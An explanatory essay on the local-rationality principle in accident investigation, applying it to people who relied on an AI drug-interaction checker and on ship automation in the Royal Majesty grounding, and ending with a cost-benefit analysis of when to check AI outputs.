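# Local rationality and decisions to rely on AI outputs before failures

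## What is local rationality, and what does it replace?

Local rationality is the principle that people do what makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, their knowledge and the focus of their attention. Accident investigators use it to explain decisions that look like mistakes in hindsight. It developed in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine as an alternative to error attribution, the more familiar practice of explaining a failure by what someone did wrong or failed to do. Either approach can be used to explain why someone acted on an AI system's output that turned out to be wrong.

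In an invented case, a hospital pharmacist working through the evening's prescriptions reaches an antibiotic for a patient who already takes a blood thinner. She enters both drugs into the AI tool that the hospital bought for checking combinations, reads "no interaction found" and approves the order. The two drugs do interact, and four days later the patient has a serious internal bleed.

An investigator who attributes the failure to the pharmacist's error can finish the report in an afternoon. The investigator writes that she trusted the software too much and didn't confirm its answer in the drug reference, which hospital policy requires. The investigator then recommends a reminder to all staff and a training session for her.

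An investigator who starts from local rationality asks why approving the order seemed sensible to the pharmacist. Suppose thirty orders were waiting, and the wards had complained about late doses. In eight months, the tool had caught every blood-thinner interaction she knew of. A clerk had entered the antibiotic under a trade name the tool did not recognise, and the tool showed the same green line for unrecognised drugs as for safe pairs. She was on the telephone about a child's dose when the line appeared. Both investigators describe the same omission, but this one also finds a fault in the display that can mislead other pharmacists.

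Sidney Dekker, a human-factors researcher, contrasts two views of human error in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002). In the old view, error causes accidents, and safety means protecting a basically sound system from unreliable people. In the new view, error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system, and an investigator who finds an error still has to explain it.

### Goals, knowledge and attention

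Most work serves several goals at once, and some of them conflict. In Dekker's example, an anaesthetist wants a long examination before an operation for the patient's safety, but surgeons and others are pressing to keep to the timetable. The goals that matter are the ones people were actually pursuing. EUROCONTROL's *Principle 2. Local Rationality* (2014), guidance from the European air-traffic organisation, warns that these may differ from an organisation's written goals, and that people tend to judge performance by the written ones.

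Knowledge here means what a person could bring to mind in that situation, which is usually less than everything they have learned. Researchers call knowledge inert when someone has learned it but does not recall it in the situation at hand. The pharmacist may well have correctly answered an exam question about this same interaction and still not have thought of it while looking at a green line.

People's attention depends on their goals and their current understanding, though a loud or sudden signal can draw it elsewhere. Together, the three parts determine what a person was in a position to notice. They also differ between people involved in the same event. The prescriber, the clerk and the manager who bought the tool each had their own goals and knowledge. Under the EUROCONTROL guidance, investigators should collect these viewpoints without forcing them into one.

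### Where the idea comes from

Local rationality builds on Herbert Simon's 1957 principle of bounded rationality, that the mind's capacity for solving complex problems is very small compared with the size of the problems. People therefore "satisfice", Simon's word for settling for simplified methods that work well enough. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) combines this with the computer scientist Allen Newell's principle that people use what they know to pursue their goals. Woods and colleagues chose the word "local" for discussions of error because behaviour is "rational, though possibly erroneous" from the person's point of view at the time.

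Woods and colleagues also argued that it makes little sense to measure people against an ideal procedure that nobody with finite time and memory could follow. Analysts should instead trace how the person worked on the problem and find where limited knowledge or processing led to a breakdown. Woods and colleagues did not think better machines would remove the difficulty, since every problem-solver has finite resources. Even for problems of moderate size, they note, exact Bayesian inference (the textbook way of revising beliefs in light of evidence) can require exponentially growing amounts of computation.

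Dekker brought the idea into accident investigation. He gave investigators a question to ask (why did this assessment or action make sense to the people involved at the time?), an account of how hindsight interferes, and a five-step method of reconstruction. He also stated the idea more strongly. Woods and colleagues call local rationality an assumption, while Dekker writes that what people do makes sense to them because "it has to, otherwise they would not do it". This stronger wording causes a problem discussed later.

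Psych Safety's *Local Rationality*, a summary for practitioners, traces the concept to the philosopher Karl Popper in 1963 and treats Simon's work as a further contribution. Woods and colleagues name Simon and Newell when they introduce the term, and Dekker names Simon when he explains its origin. Neither mentions Popper there. Popper's ideas may be related, but these investigators trace their own concept to Simon. Psych Safety also holds that local rationality goes further than Simon did because it drops the notion of a hidden correct decision. That departs from the 1994 text, whose phrase "possibly erroneous" presupposes that a decision can be wrong. In the pharmacist's case, for example, the drug reference contained the right answer.

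### Explaining and justifying

Explaining the pharmacist's decision in this way does not imply that it was correct. Woods and colleagues accept that some assessments and actions are clearly erroneous, and they use the principle to find out how those errors happen.

The investigator has not called her blameless either. Psych Safety uses the case of Harold Shipman, the English family doctor who murdered patients, to show that conduct can look locally rational and still hide malevolent intent, so an investigator has to examine intent rather than assume good faith. An explanation gives a person's reasons, while a justification also claims that those reasons were good enough. That claim requires a standard of conduct, which a description of the person's viewpoint cannot supply. Who should answer for the harm is a separate question.

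The principle also doesn't imply that anyone else would have approved the order. It concerns this pharmacist's goals, knowledge and attention, and a colleague with different experience might have checked the reference book. Dekker conflates the two claims in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*. In his substitution test, the investigator asks whether similar people in the same situation would find the action sensible. If they would not, he suggests, sabotage or psychiatric disorder may be the better explanation. But many such actions have other explanations. A pharmacist who misremembered her training and believed that the tool covered every trade name would act reasonably on that belief, even if her colleagues found the approval baffling. The test is more useful for deciding where to look for an explanation. If most colleagues would have approved the order, the explanation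 probably lies in something they all share, such as the display, and if few would have, it more likely lies in something particular to her.

### What knowing the outcome does to a judge

Two lines of experiment suggest that this is more than a matter of taste, because people who know the outcome cannot set that knowledge aside and judge the decision fairly.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was. The founding paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, appeared in 1975 and was reprinted as Fischhoff (2003). Fischhoff gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. A "Before" group read the passage alone. Four "After" groups read it with an added sentence that gave an ending and presented it as true. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four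 got a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the passage.

Fischhoff ran this design six times, with four different events, for a total of 24 comparisons between groups. In all 24, the students who had read an ending thought it more likely than the Before group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, the Before group put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while students who believed that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Reading an ending also changed which details seemed important. Students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read no ending rated it at 4.28.

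Two further experiments come closer to the task of an accident investigator, who has to reconstruct what another person could have foreseen. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the reported ending still gained 9.2 points. He then asked 94 others to guess how students who did not know the ending had answered, and the gain was 8.7 points. Both groups kept most of the distortion, and neither figure differs reliably from the original 10.8. The retrospective *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) also traces the bias to people's failure to realise how far observing an event has changed their perception.

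The size of the effect is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear bias among 890 people, with a standardised effect of 0.60, meaning the groups differed by 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment on ignoring the ending with 431 Brazilians and found no difference between the groups, though pooling all the comparisons showed a small effect of 0.12. FORRT lists a second failed replication, from 2024, but its title and quoted result are so close to those of Seda and colleagues that the two may describe the same sample. All these studies used short vignettes, whereas an investigator spends months with a case, which might weaken or strengthen the bias.

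Outcome bias is a different fault, in which a judge may know the odds and still rate a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated it by stating the odds. In one of their cases, a man of 55 has heart pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the decision and the information behind it were the same. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. One was unsure, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

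This result has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found standardised effects between 0.77 and 1.1. Among participants who said outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64. Professionals show the effect too. Woods and colleagues report a study in which anaesthetists read descriptions of identical care and consistently rated it substandard when the patient had a bad outcome.

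Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome can be fair evidence of the quality of a decision. A judge who has no idea what the decision-maker knew may reasonably suspect that a disaster followed from a bad decision. That suspicion should weaken as the judge learns what the person knew, which is a good reason to find that out before passing judgment. In the studies that Woods and colleagues review, telling people about hindsight bias did not reduce it, but asking them to explain how each possible outcome could have come about worked better. For the pharmacist, that would mean writing down how the same evening would have looked if the two drugs had been safe together, and on the facts supposed above, it would have looked the same.

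### Three distortions in an investigation

Dekker describes three ways hindsight affects the evidence itself. Much of his material comes from the crash of American Airlines flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995.

Investigators can pick fragments out of a long record and regroup them into a neat story. The official report on the Cali crash concluded that the crew were in a hurry. It cited the captain's request to keep the speed up in the descent and, ten minutes later, a four-second exchange in which the pilots accepted a different runway. Dekker objects that each remark had its own context, and that much happened in between to change what the pilots thought. In his view, the investigators knew the outcome and then looked for signs of hurry. His warning is sound, but it does not prove that the crew were unhurried. The first officer's remark at the time, "we'll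 have to scramble to get down", is evidence that they were hurrying. However, the report gave no argument that the fragments belonged together.

Investigators can also list what people could have done. After USAir flight 1016 flew into windshear (a sudden change in the wind) at Charlotte in 1994, the official report stated that the aircraft could have made it through if the crew had held the nose 15 degrees up, set a particular thrust and retracted the landing gear on schedule. Such statements help in designing countermeasures, as Dekker acknowledges, but they don't explain why the crew acted as they did. They also present continuous work as a series of separate choices that someone kept getting wrong. The pharmacist could have opened the drug reference, but when she approved the order, she may not have realized she had a choice to make.

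The remaining distortion is judging people against rules and cues that the investigator found afterwards. Searching the manuals after an accident nearly always turns up a rule that someone did not follow. But people also depart from procedures on ordinary days, so a departure alone cannot explain why this day ended badly. If every pharmacist in the hospital skips the second check on every shift, they also skipped it on the many shifts when nobody was harmed.

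It is a mistake to assume that people should have noticed every cue that was present. Boeing, which built the Cali aircraft, listed the signs by which the crew could have known that they were turning left, towards the mountains: a curved path on the map display, a course needle displaced to the right, about 16 degrees of bank, and moving heading indicators. Boeing included the qualification that the map would have helped only "if selected". Dekker responds with a distinction from Woods and colleagues between available data, which were physically present, and observable data, which someone doing that job at that moment could have noticed and understood, given their tasks and focus of attention. Information about the interaction between the pharmacist's two drugs was available, since she could have opened the reference with one click. Whether it was observable depends on whether anything on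 her screen gave her a reason to click.

### What error attribution does well

Error attribution remains in use for good reasons. It is quick, and a hospital with three hundred dispensing incidents a year cannot reconstruct them all. Attributions can also be counted. Woods and colleagues observe that bad outcomes are fairly easy to spot and add up. Analysts can also classify faults in the way people worked and compare them across otherwise dissimilar cases. A tally of orders that staff approved based on the tool's output alone might reveal a pattern that no single reconstruction would show. Even critics of blaming the operator build such classifications. Shappell and Wiegmann, whom Dekker quotes in arguing against dismissing accidents as human error, wrote about a widely used scheme for sorting errors into types. An attribution of error also identifies something to fix, which a detailed account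 of the context may not do.

Dekker's more sweeping claim in *Accidents Are Normal*, that human error does not exist as a separate kind of performance, would mean discarding much of this. Woods and colleagues ask only that whoever calls an action erroneous state the standard it fell short of. "She did not consult a second source, which the policy of March requires" meets that demand and can be counted, unlike "She was careless." But the count records how often people skip the check, not why, so the obvious fix is to give another instruction to people who already had one.

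### Is the principle empty?

The most serious objection to local rationality is that it cannot be proven wrong. One can always say afterwards that an action made sense to the person who performed it, and a principle that fits every possible action cannot explain any particular one. Dekker's "it has to" invites this objection, because if acting proves that the action made sense, then saying it made sense to someone adds nothing to saying that they did it.

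The best reply is that the general principle, as distinct from its particular uses, is a working assumption. It gives investigators a reason to keep looking when an action seems senseless, and nobody tests it by a single case. It also has exceptions. For example, a person who means to click "hold" and hits "approve" has done something that made no sense to her. The EUROCONTROL guidance allows for this by claiming only that "in most cases" people would not do what did not make sense to them, which is more defensible than a claim without exceptions.

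A reconstruction, by contrast, makes claims that other people can check. The account of the pharmacist's evening says that there were thirty orders in the queue, that the tool had gone eight months without a miss that she knew of, that a green line appeared for an unrecognised name, and that a telephone call came at that minute. If the tool's log showed that it had missed two interactions in the previous month and that she had reported both herself, this would be strong evidence against the claim that experience had taught her to trust it. The investigator would then have to find a better account or admit to having none. Dekker asks investigators to leave a trace from the raw record to the conclusion that others can follow and dispute. He considers even a good account an approximation, open to revision when new evidence comes in.

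However, the reply is only as strong as the evidence. When the record is thin, a sympathetic investigator can assume whatever goals and beliefs would make the action reasonable. The result is the kind of neat story Dekker complains about, but in the person's favour. In the pharmacist's case, most of the claims that can be checked are about what the tool displayed that evening and in the months before.

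## How is a decision reconstructed when the record survives?

Dekker's method of reconstruction has five steps. An investigator sets out the events in the language of the work, divides them into episodes, establishes how the world looked in each one, identifies people's goals, knowledge and focus of attention, and only then applies psychological concepts. Dekker puts these concepts last because analysts tend to jump from a detail to a label. An analyst who notes that someone misjudged a closing speed and writes "loss of situation awareness" has drawn a conclusion that nobody else can verify.

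The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a good case for trying the method because the ship's officers relied on an incorrect automated output, and most of what produced that output survived. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 on 10 June, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

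Two accounts of the *Royal Majesty*'s grounding draw on much the same evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), lists the officers' "overreliance" on automation first among the causes. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) re-examines the voyage from the crew's point of view.

### Setting out the events

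The investigator first writes a plain chronology with as few psychological words as possible. It should include "The port lookout reported a yellow light at about 20:30, and the second officer acknowledged the report", but not "The second officer ignored a warning", which assumes that he took the light for a warning. Dekker considers even "decision making" and "diagnosis" too broad for this stage, since each covers a lot of behaviour that the investigator has yet to examine.

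Dekker suggests searching the record for points where people changed what they were doing, for actions that altered the process they were managing, and for changes that a machine made by itself. The Royal Majesty's record contains all of these. Soon after departure, the navigator set the autopilot to follow a programmed track. Within the hour, the satellite receiver switched modes by itself. At 22:20 the next evening, the ship suddenly veered and the second officer switched to manual steering, his first action that suggests he thought something was wrong.

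Dividing the events into episodes also means choosing where to start. Dekker concedes that no accident has a true beginning, and asks only that investigators state and explain their choice. Lützhöft and Dekker begin at departure, when the cable to the GPS antenna came apart. Their second episode is the ocean crossing, and their third runs from the first buoy to the grounding. They could have begun four months earlier, when the company moved the antenna to improve reception. That move may be why the cable lay unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people walked.

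### How the world looked from the bridge

The third step is to compare the state of the ship and its instruments with what people did. For the Royal Majesty, this means tracing one fault through several pieces of equipment.

When the cable parted, the GPS receiver lost its satellites and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not account for drift from wind or current. The receiver chirped like a wristwatch alarm for less than a second and displayed the codes "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no satellite solution), but the position figures looked the same as before. According to Lützhöft and Dekker, the letters were about one-sixth the size of those figures, on a screen of about 7.5 by 9 centimetres that stood on a chart table behind a curtain.

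The receiver also flagged its positions as invalid in the data it sent to the autopilot. However, it still labelled them as coming from a GPS device, and the autopilot, made by another company, checked the label but not the flag. The NTSB traced this to an industry data standard that had no agreed way to indicate dead reckoning. The autopilot's designers had assumed that a GPS device without satellite signals would send blank fields.

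As a check, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. But both calculations now used the same compass and speed log, and the autopilot regularly refreshed its position from the receiver's. The two therefore agreed throughout the voyage, however far the ship drifted. The map on the radar screen used the same positions and showed the ship on its track.

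The table lists the main events alongside the state of the ship. Loran-C is a separate navigation system that uses radio stations on land. BA and BB are the first two buoys that a northbound ship meets in the shipping lanes to Boston.

| Time | On the bridge | The ship and its instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 12:30 | The harbour pilot leaves; the navigator finds GPS and Loran-C within about a mile of each other | The receiver has satellites |
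| 12:52 | The ship is on a north-north-westerly course | The receiver loses its satellites |
| 13:09–13:11 | The ocean passage begins | Satellite data return for under three minutes, then stop for good |
| 10 June, 17:00 and 18:00 | The chief officer plots GPS positions and, by his account, compares them with Loran-C | The ship is well to the west of its track |
| 19:20 | The chief officer takes a passing radar target for the BA buoy | The target is probably the AR buoy, 15 miles from BA |
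| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights | Radio towers on Nantucket carry red lights |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat calls a "cruise boat" by radio | The ship is about 17 miles from its supposed position |
| 21:45 and 22:00 | The second officer tells the master that he has seen the BB buoy | The ship is nowhere near BB |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The ship is among the shoals |
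| 22:25 | The master has just ordered hard right rudder | The ship grounds |

The times of the satellite loss come from the bell log, an automatic recorder on the rear wall of the bridge. The log took its course and speed readings from the GPS receiver, and after the satellites were lost it recorded courses of 197° and 000° while the ship was heading about 336°. Anyone who read it would have seen that something was wrong. The log data were available for a day and a half, but neither account mentions a reason the officers had to look at them.

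### What the officers wanted, knew and noticed

For the fourth step, Dekker advises investigators to ask what was normal at that stage of the work and what other people nearby were doing. The normal task in mid-ocean was to keep the ship on its track and plot its position on the paper chart every hour. The officers did this, walking to the chart table to read the coordinates off the GPS display and mark them. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that the officers were attending to the display, but to the part they had come to read. The procedure seemed to check the automation, but the marks were bound to agree with the map, since both came from the same receiver.

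The officers had learned what a GPS failure looked like from experience on this ship. Before the company moved the antenna, reception had sometimes failed for a few minutes. When that happened, the map jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded, which the crew called "chopping". On this voyage the map was steady and the alarm stayed silent, so from experience they had reason to think the GPS was working.

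It is less clear how well the officers understood the receiver's dead reckoning mode. Their testimony to the NTSB's inquiry indicated that they knew what the two codes meant and had seen them before, yet the NTSB also cites a lack of knowledge about this mode as evidence of poor training. Lützhöft and Dekker also give conflicting accounts, writing in one place that the whole bridge crew knew how the mode worked and in another that nobody was aware of the automatic switch. These statements could be reconciled if the officers knew the codes as a sign of brief interference but did not know that the receiver could go on producing smooth, believable positions for a day and a half.

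The chief officer was expecting the BA buoy when a target appeared on his radar at about the right time, bearing and distance, and it matched the buoy's mark on the map. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that he probably believed he now had two independent confirmations of his position, the map and the buoy. His position was wrong, and the radar target matched the buoy's mark by coincidence.

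The second officer took over at 20:00 from a colleague with far more experience of the ship. Soon afterwards he reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. The NTSB considered this a missed opportunity because the longer range would have shown him Nantucket. Lützhöft and Dekker describe the change as normal practice near land, where a closer view makes nearby dangers easier to see. The master then came to the bridge, looked at the chart and the map, and left without correcting anything. The second officer could easily have taken this as approval.

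Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the second officer may have thought the lookouts reported everything indiscriminately, or that a difference in rank or culture made him discount their reports, but they cite no testimony for either suggestion. His belief that the ship was on its track has better support, because he later gave it as a reason for telling the master that he had seen the BB buoy when he had not.

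### From the record to concepts

In the fifth step, the investigator retells the story in psychological terms and ties each term to particular entries in the chronology. Lützhöft and Dekker use the idea of an automation surprise, in which people discover late that a machine has been doing something they did not expect. According to research they cite, this is more likely when the machine acts without an immediate instruction, when its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and when it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. The receiver acted without an instruction when it changed mode. As evidence of gaps in understanding, they point to the officers' training, which was three weeks to a month on the job with no simulator or classroom course. As evidence of weak feedback, they point to the small codes behind the curtain.

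The NTSB adds a concept from research on flight decks, the "primary/backup inversion", in which people come to depend on a backup alarm in place of the indicator it was meant to support. The codes on the receiver were the primary sign of its condition and the autopilot's alarm was the backup, but the officers relied on the alarm. The NTSB found the same pattern in the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet near Detroit, whose crew had apparently trusted a warning system instead of checking the flaps themselves. Comparisons like this are the main reason for the fifth step, because an accident on a cruise ship and one on an airliner have little in common until someone describes them in more general terms.

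### What "overreliance" explains

"Overreliance" implies that the officers relied on the automation more than they should have. The NTSB states its standard for this judgment, the traditional practice of using at least two independent sources for a ship's position. The finding is correct by that standard, since the second officer testified that it was not his practice to use Loran-C to verify the GPS.

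The word describes the gap between what the officers did and what good seamanship required, but it doesn't explain why competent people were content with one source. Much of the NTSB's discussion of the second officer has the same limitation. The NTSB says he should have increased the radar range, looked for the flashing red light on a chart, checked Loran-C and called the master. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the US Coast Guard, adds that the chart would have shown no shallow water in the lane where he thought he was. These statements identify ways to prevent the grounding. Lützhöft and Dekker reply that he took none of these steps because, as he saw it, he was navigating safely to Boston.

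However, they are unfair to suggest that investigations like this one rely chiefly on people's motivation to explain accidents. The NTSB's statement of probable cause also names the company's failure to train its officers and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures. In the body of the report, the NTSB explains the mismatch in the data standard, the weak alarm and the poor position of the receiver. It adds that the installer never connected a loud external alarm that the receiver could have triggered. It even suggests why one source seemed enough. The GPS had been reliable for years, and the officers may have concluded that they no longer needed a second source.

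Of the NTSB's 28 new recommendations, about 18 concern equipment, its installation or the standards for it, and only five concern how officers keep watch. The NTSB wanted alarms that continue until someone silences them, autopilots that compare positions from several receivers, and a data standard that identifies dead-reckoned positions. It also wanted manufacturers and operators to do failure modes and effects analyses, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and trace the consequences of each.

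Lützhöft and Dekker make a more general recommendation, that automation should become a "team player" whose activities people can observe and direct. They say displays should highlight changes, help people anticipate what comes next, and present information as patterns that can be taken in at a glance. A display of the ship's projected drift might well have helped, provided that it drew on a second source of position. They also suggest showing how hard it is for a machine to stay on target, but this would not have helped, since all the data reaching the autopilot put the ship on its track. The NTSB's list is more useful for preventing another grounding of this kind, but Lützhöft and Dekker better explain why the officers' checks reassured them, which matters when the next system has a different fault.

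Lützhöft and Dekker's account also leaves out the depth alarm, which should have warned the bridge when there were less than 3 metres of water under the keel. Someone had left it at 0, the setting for harbour. The NTSB estimates that the correct setting might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Explaining the wrong setting from the crew's side would mean finding out who normally reset the alarm after departure and what would have reminded that person to do it.

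### Asking the people who were there

Goals, knowledge and attention leave few physical traces, so much of the evidence for the fourth step has to come from interviews. *Local rationality questions* (Roe, 2024), a guide published by England's maternity safety investigators, groups interview questions under five headings: the situation, thoughts and decision making, preparedness, communication, and anticipation. An interviewer might ask what the person was seeing and hearing, what they were focusing on, what they were trying to achieve and what they expected to happen. One of the better questions is how they would have described the situation to a colleague at that point, which draws out what they understood then. Roe reminds interviewers to ask about the aims people had before the outcome was known, and to avoid the word "mistake" when speaking to staff.

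Many of the questions come from work by the psychologist Gary Klein and others on the critical decision method. According to Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, he developed the method in 1988 with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, during a project on fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. The interviewer selects a real, non-routine event that required expert judgment and asks a flexible series of questions about how the interviewee made decisions during it.

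*Critical Incident Technique*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) on a closely related method, sets out three steps. The person first describes the incident from beginning to end. The analyst then builds a timeline that includes both physical events, such as alarms, and what the person thought and perceived. The analyst chooses particular points to ask the person about in detail only after building the timeline.

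The critical decision method needs to be adapted somewhat for cases of misplaced reliance. A fire commander may well remember the moment of choosing to pull a crew out of a building. The second officer had no such moment before 22:20, because until then his watch seemed ordinary to him. An interviewer would have to use the record to choose which moments to ask about, for example by asking what he expected to see on the port side at 20:30 and what lookouts usually reported on that stretch. His answers would still be subject to the limits of memory.

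Some of Roe's questions invite hindsight. One asks whether other options should have been available, and another asks what training or information might have helped. Both help in drafting recommendations, but they suggest that something was missing, so an interviewer would do better to leave them until the person has finished describing the events.

The officers of the Royal Majesty gave sworn testimony to a Coast Guard inquiry rather than interviews of this kind. The ship had grounded in international waters, so the NTSB took part only by permission and could not summon witnesses or records. After the hearing, the NTSB learned that fishermen had tried to call a cruise ship on channel 16, the distress and calling frequency. By then the company had dismissed the second officer and he had left the country, and nobody had asked him whether he was listening to that channel.

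### Trying to refute the account

Dekker regards every reconstruction as provisional. He quotes David Woods's condition for believing one, that it should account for all the known data and resolve every anomaly. The physical part of the Royal Majesty account nearly meets this condition.

On 6 July 1995, representatives of the NTSB, the cruise line and Raytheon, the receiver's manufacturer, tested the ship's receiver and antenna at Raytheon's headquarters. They first tested a new set from stock for comparison. When they broke the connection in the outer shield of the antenna cable, the receiver switched to dead reckoning within two or three seconds, chirped once and kept sending updated positions. A short circuit in the cable stopped the output altogether, and removing the compass and speed data as well as the satellite signal froze the position. If the broken shield had stopped the output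 or frozen the position, the autopilot should have reacted and the account would have been wrong. The tests also showed that one to three strands of shield wire could keep the antenna working, which might explain why the satellite signal briefly came back at 13:09.

The bell log provided a separate check. If the log had gone on recording sensible courses until the next morning, the ship would not have had time to drift so far. The NTSB estimates that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, or about 11 miles of drift over 33 hours, and attributes part of the remaining drift to wind on the ship's tall sides. The buoys are also consistent with this account, since a steady drift of 17 miles by 22:25 implies about 15 miles by 19:20, which is the distance between the buoy the chief officer expected and the one he probably saw.

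The account of what the officers perceived is less certain, and parts of it conflict with the record. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that a busy departure, with the pilot getting off, drowned out the receiver's chirp. But the pilot left at about 12:30, and the receiver lost its satellites at 12:52 and again at 13:11. The bridge may have been fairly busy at 12:52, when the ship was settling onto its ocean course, but it was less busy by 13:11. The NTSB gives a more plausible explanation, that the chirp was very short and the receiver was too far from the officers' usual position for them to hear it.

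Lützhöft and Dekker also write that the second officer could not have seen the fishing boats on his radar, because he had set it to a 6-mile range. The radio transcript makes this doubtful. At 20:43 one fisherman said he had been watching the ship for half an hour and had first picked it up 8 miles away. At about 14 knots, the ship would have covered 7 miles in that time, and the NTSB reports that it passed within a mile of the boats. The boats were therefore probably well inside his radar's range. That doesn't show that he connected them with the radio call, but his reasons for disregarding the call should be re-examined.

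The chief officer's testimony about Loran-C is the hardest anomaly to explain. He testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 Loran-C put the ship about a mile south-east of the GPS position. If the drift was steady, the ship was already about 14 miles west-south-west of the GPS position. Loran-C gave the correct position at the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence of an earlier fault. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that two sets of coordinates are hard to compare without plotting them. That might explain how someone could overlook a difference, but not why he reported a specific distance in the wrong direction. Fourteen miles in those waters is also roughly a quarter of a degree of longitude, which an experienced navigator should notice in the figures. He may have misremembered, misread the display or never made the comparison, and the surviving evidence does not show which.

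When the master asked the second officer whether he had seen the BB buoy, he said yes twice, although he had not seen it. The NTSB says that he deliberately misinformed the master. The second officer explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Lützhöft and Dekker propose that, to him, reporting the buoy may have meant the same as reporting that the ship had reached the buoy's position. His belief that the ship was on track could explain why the missing buoy did not alarm him, but it is not enough to explain why he claimed to have seen it instead of saying that he had missed it. To explain that, an investigator would need to know how officers on this ship usually answered such questions and what they expected to happen if they said no.

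An unidentified voice on channel 16 interrupted the fishermen and asked them in English to change channel. A company spokesperson later said the voice might have been the second officer's, but the NTSB could not confirm this. About two minutes later, someone on one of the boats read out the cruise ship's true position in English. If the voice was the second officer's, he was probably listening and took the position for another ship's. This would fit what Lützhöft and Dekker say about the strength of his belief, but it would also mean that he had far better information than their account assumes.

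### What made the reconstruction possible

None of these checks would have been possible without three things.

- **Living witnesses.** The master, the watch officers and the lookouts all survived to give their accounts, most of them within a week. The pilots of a military helicopter that crashed in Scotland in 1994, a case that Dekker describes, did not survive. An official inquiry found them guilty of gross negligence, and nobody could hear their side.
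- **Surviving equipment.** The NTSB took possession of the receiver and antenna on 15 June, five days after the grounding. The bell log, the course recorder and the paper chart survived as well.
- **A known failure that engineers could repeat.** Anyone with the same model of receiver could break the cable's shield connection and see what the officers' display had shown. The new receiver from Raytheon's stock behaved in the same way as the one from the ship.

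## When does it make sense to accept an AI output without checking it?

A user who verified every AI output in full would often gain nothing from having the tool, so the practical question is which outputs to check. The answer depends on the chance that the output is wrong (p), the chance that a check would catch the error (q), the loss that catching it would avoid (L) and the cost of checking (c). On average, a check saves p × q × L, so it pays when

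p × q × L > c

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company uses an AI tool to read claim forms. The tool misreads 1% of them, a check catches 80% of the misreadings, and each one caught saves $500. A check therefore saves $4 on average but costs $10 of the clerk's time, so the clerk does better to skip it. Sooner or later a misread form will cause trouble, and an investigator will find that the clerk did not check it. Skipping the check was still a good decision given the odds, even though the outcome was bad.

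With these figures, checking is worth the cost once the tool misreads more than 2.5% of forms. Now suppose the supplier replaces the model behind the tool without announcing it, and the error rate rises to 4%. A check now saves $16 on average, so the clerk should check every form. But the screen looks the same as before, so the clerk has no sign that anything has changed.

Occasional spot checks would not help much. Each check has a 3.2% chance of finding a misreading at the new error rate (4% × 80%), compared with 0.8% at the old rate. If the clerk checks 30 forms over two weeks, the chance of finding no misreadings is 38% at the new rate (0.968³⁰) and 79% at the old one (0.992³⁰). Finding none is therefore only about twice as likely if the error rate hasn't changed. The clerk would need 93 checks, or about six weeks at the same pace, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one misreading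 at the new rate.

Finding a misreading wouldn't settle whether the model had changed either, since the clerk has a 21% chance of finding at least one in 30 checks at the old error rate. If the clerk initially saw a 5% chance that the model had changed, finding one or more misreadings should raise that estimate to about 13%. Checking every form is worthwhile only when the estimate passes 50%.

A check also provides information about the error rate, a benefit the inequality doesn't count. This information is worth little to one clerk but a lot to the company. If a hundred clerks each made 30 spot checks and pooled the results, they would expect to find about 24 misreadings at the old rate and 96 at the new one, a clear difference. Each clerk can therefore reasonably skip the checks while the company misses a rise in errors that the pooled results would have revealed.

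The inequality is a standard for judging whether a decision was a good bet given the information the person could have had. Few people would calculate it when deciding, and a decision can be locally rational without meeting this standard.

### Rare errors with high stakes

The pharmacist who approved the antibiotic had a better reason to check than the clerk. Suppose that a missed drug interaction costs $2,000 on average, since most do little harm and a few do a great deal. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of them and costs $2 of her time on a quiet evening. Checking is then worthwhile if the tool is wrong more than once in 800 answers. With thirty orders waiting, a check also delays other patients' doses, so it might cost $10, and checking would be worthwhile only if the tool is wrong more than once in 160 answers.

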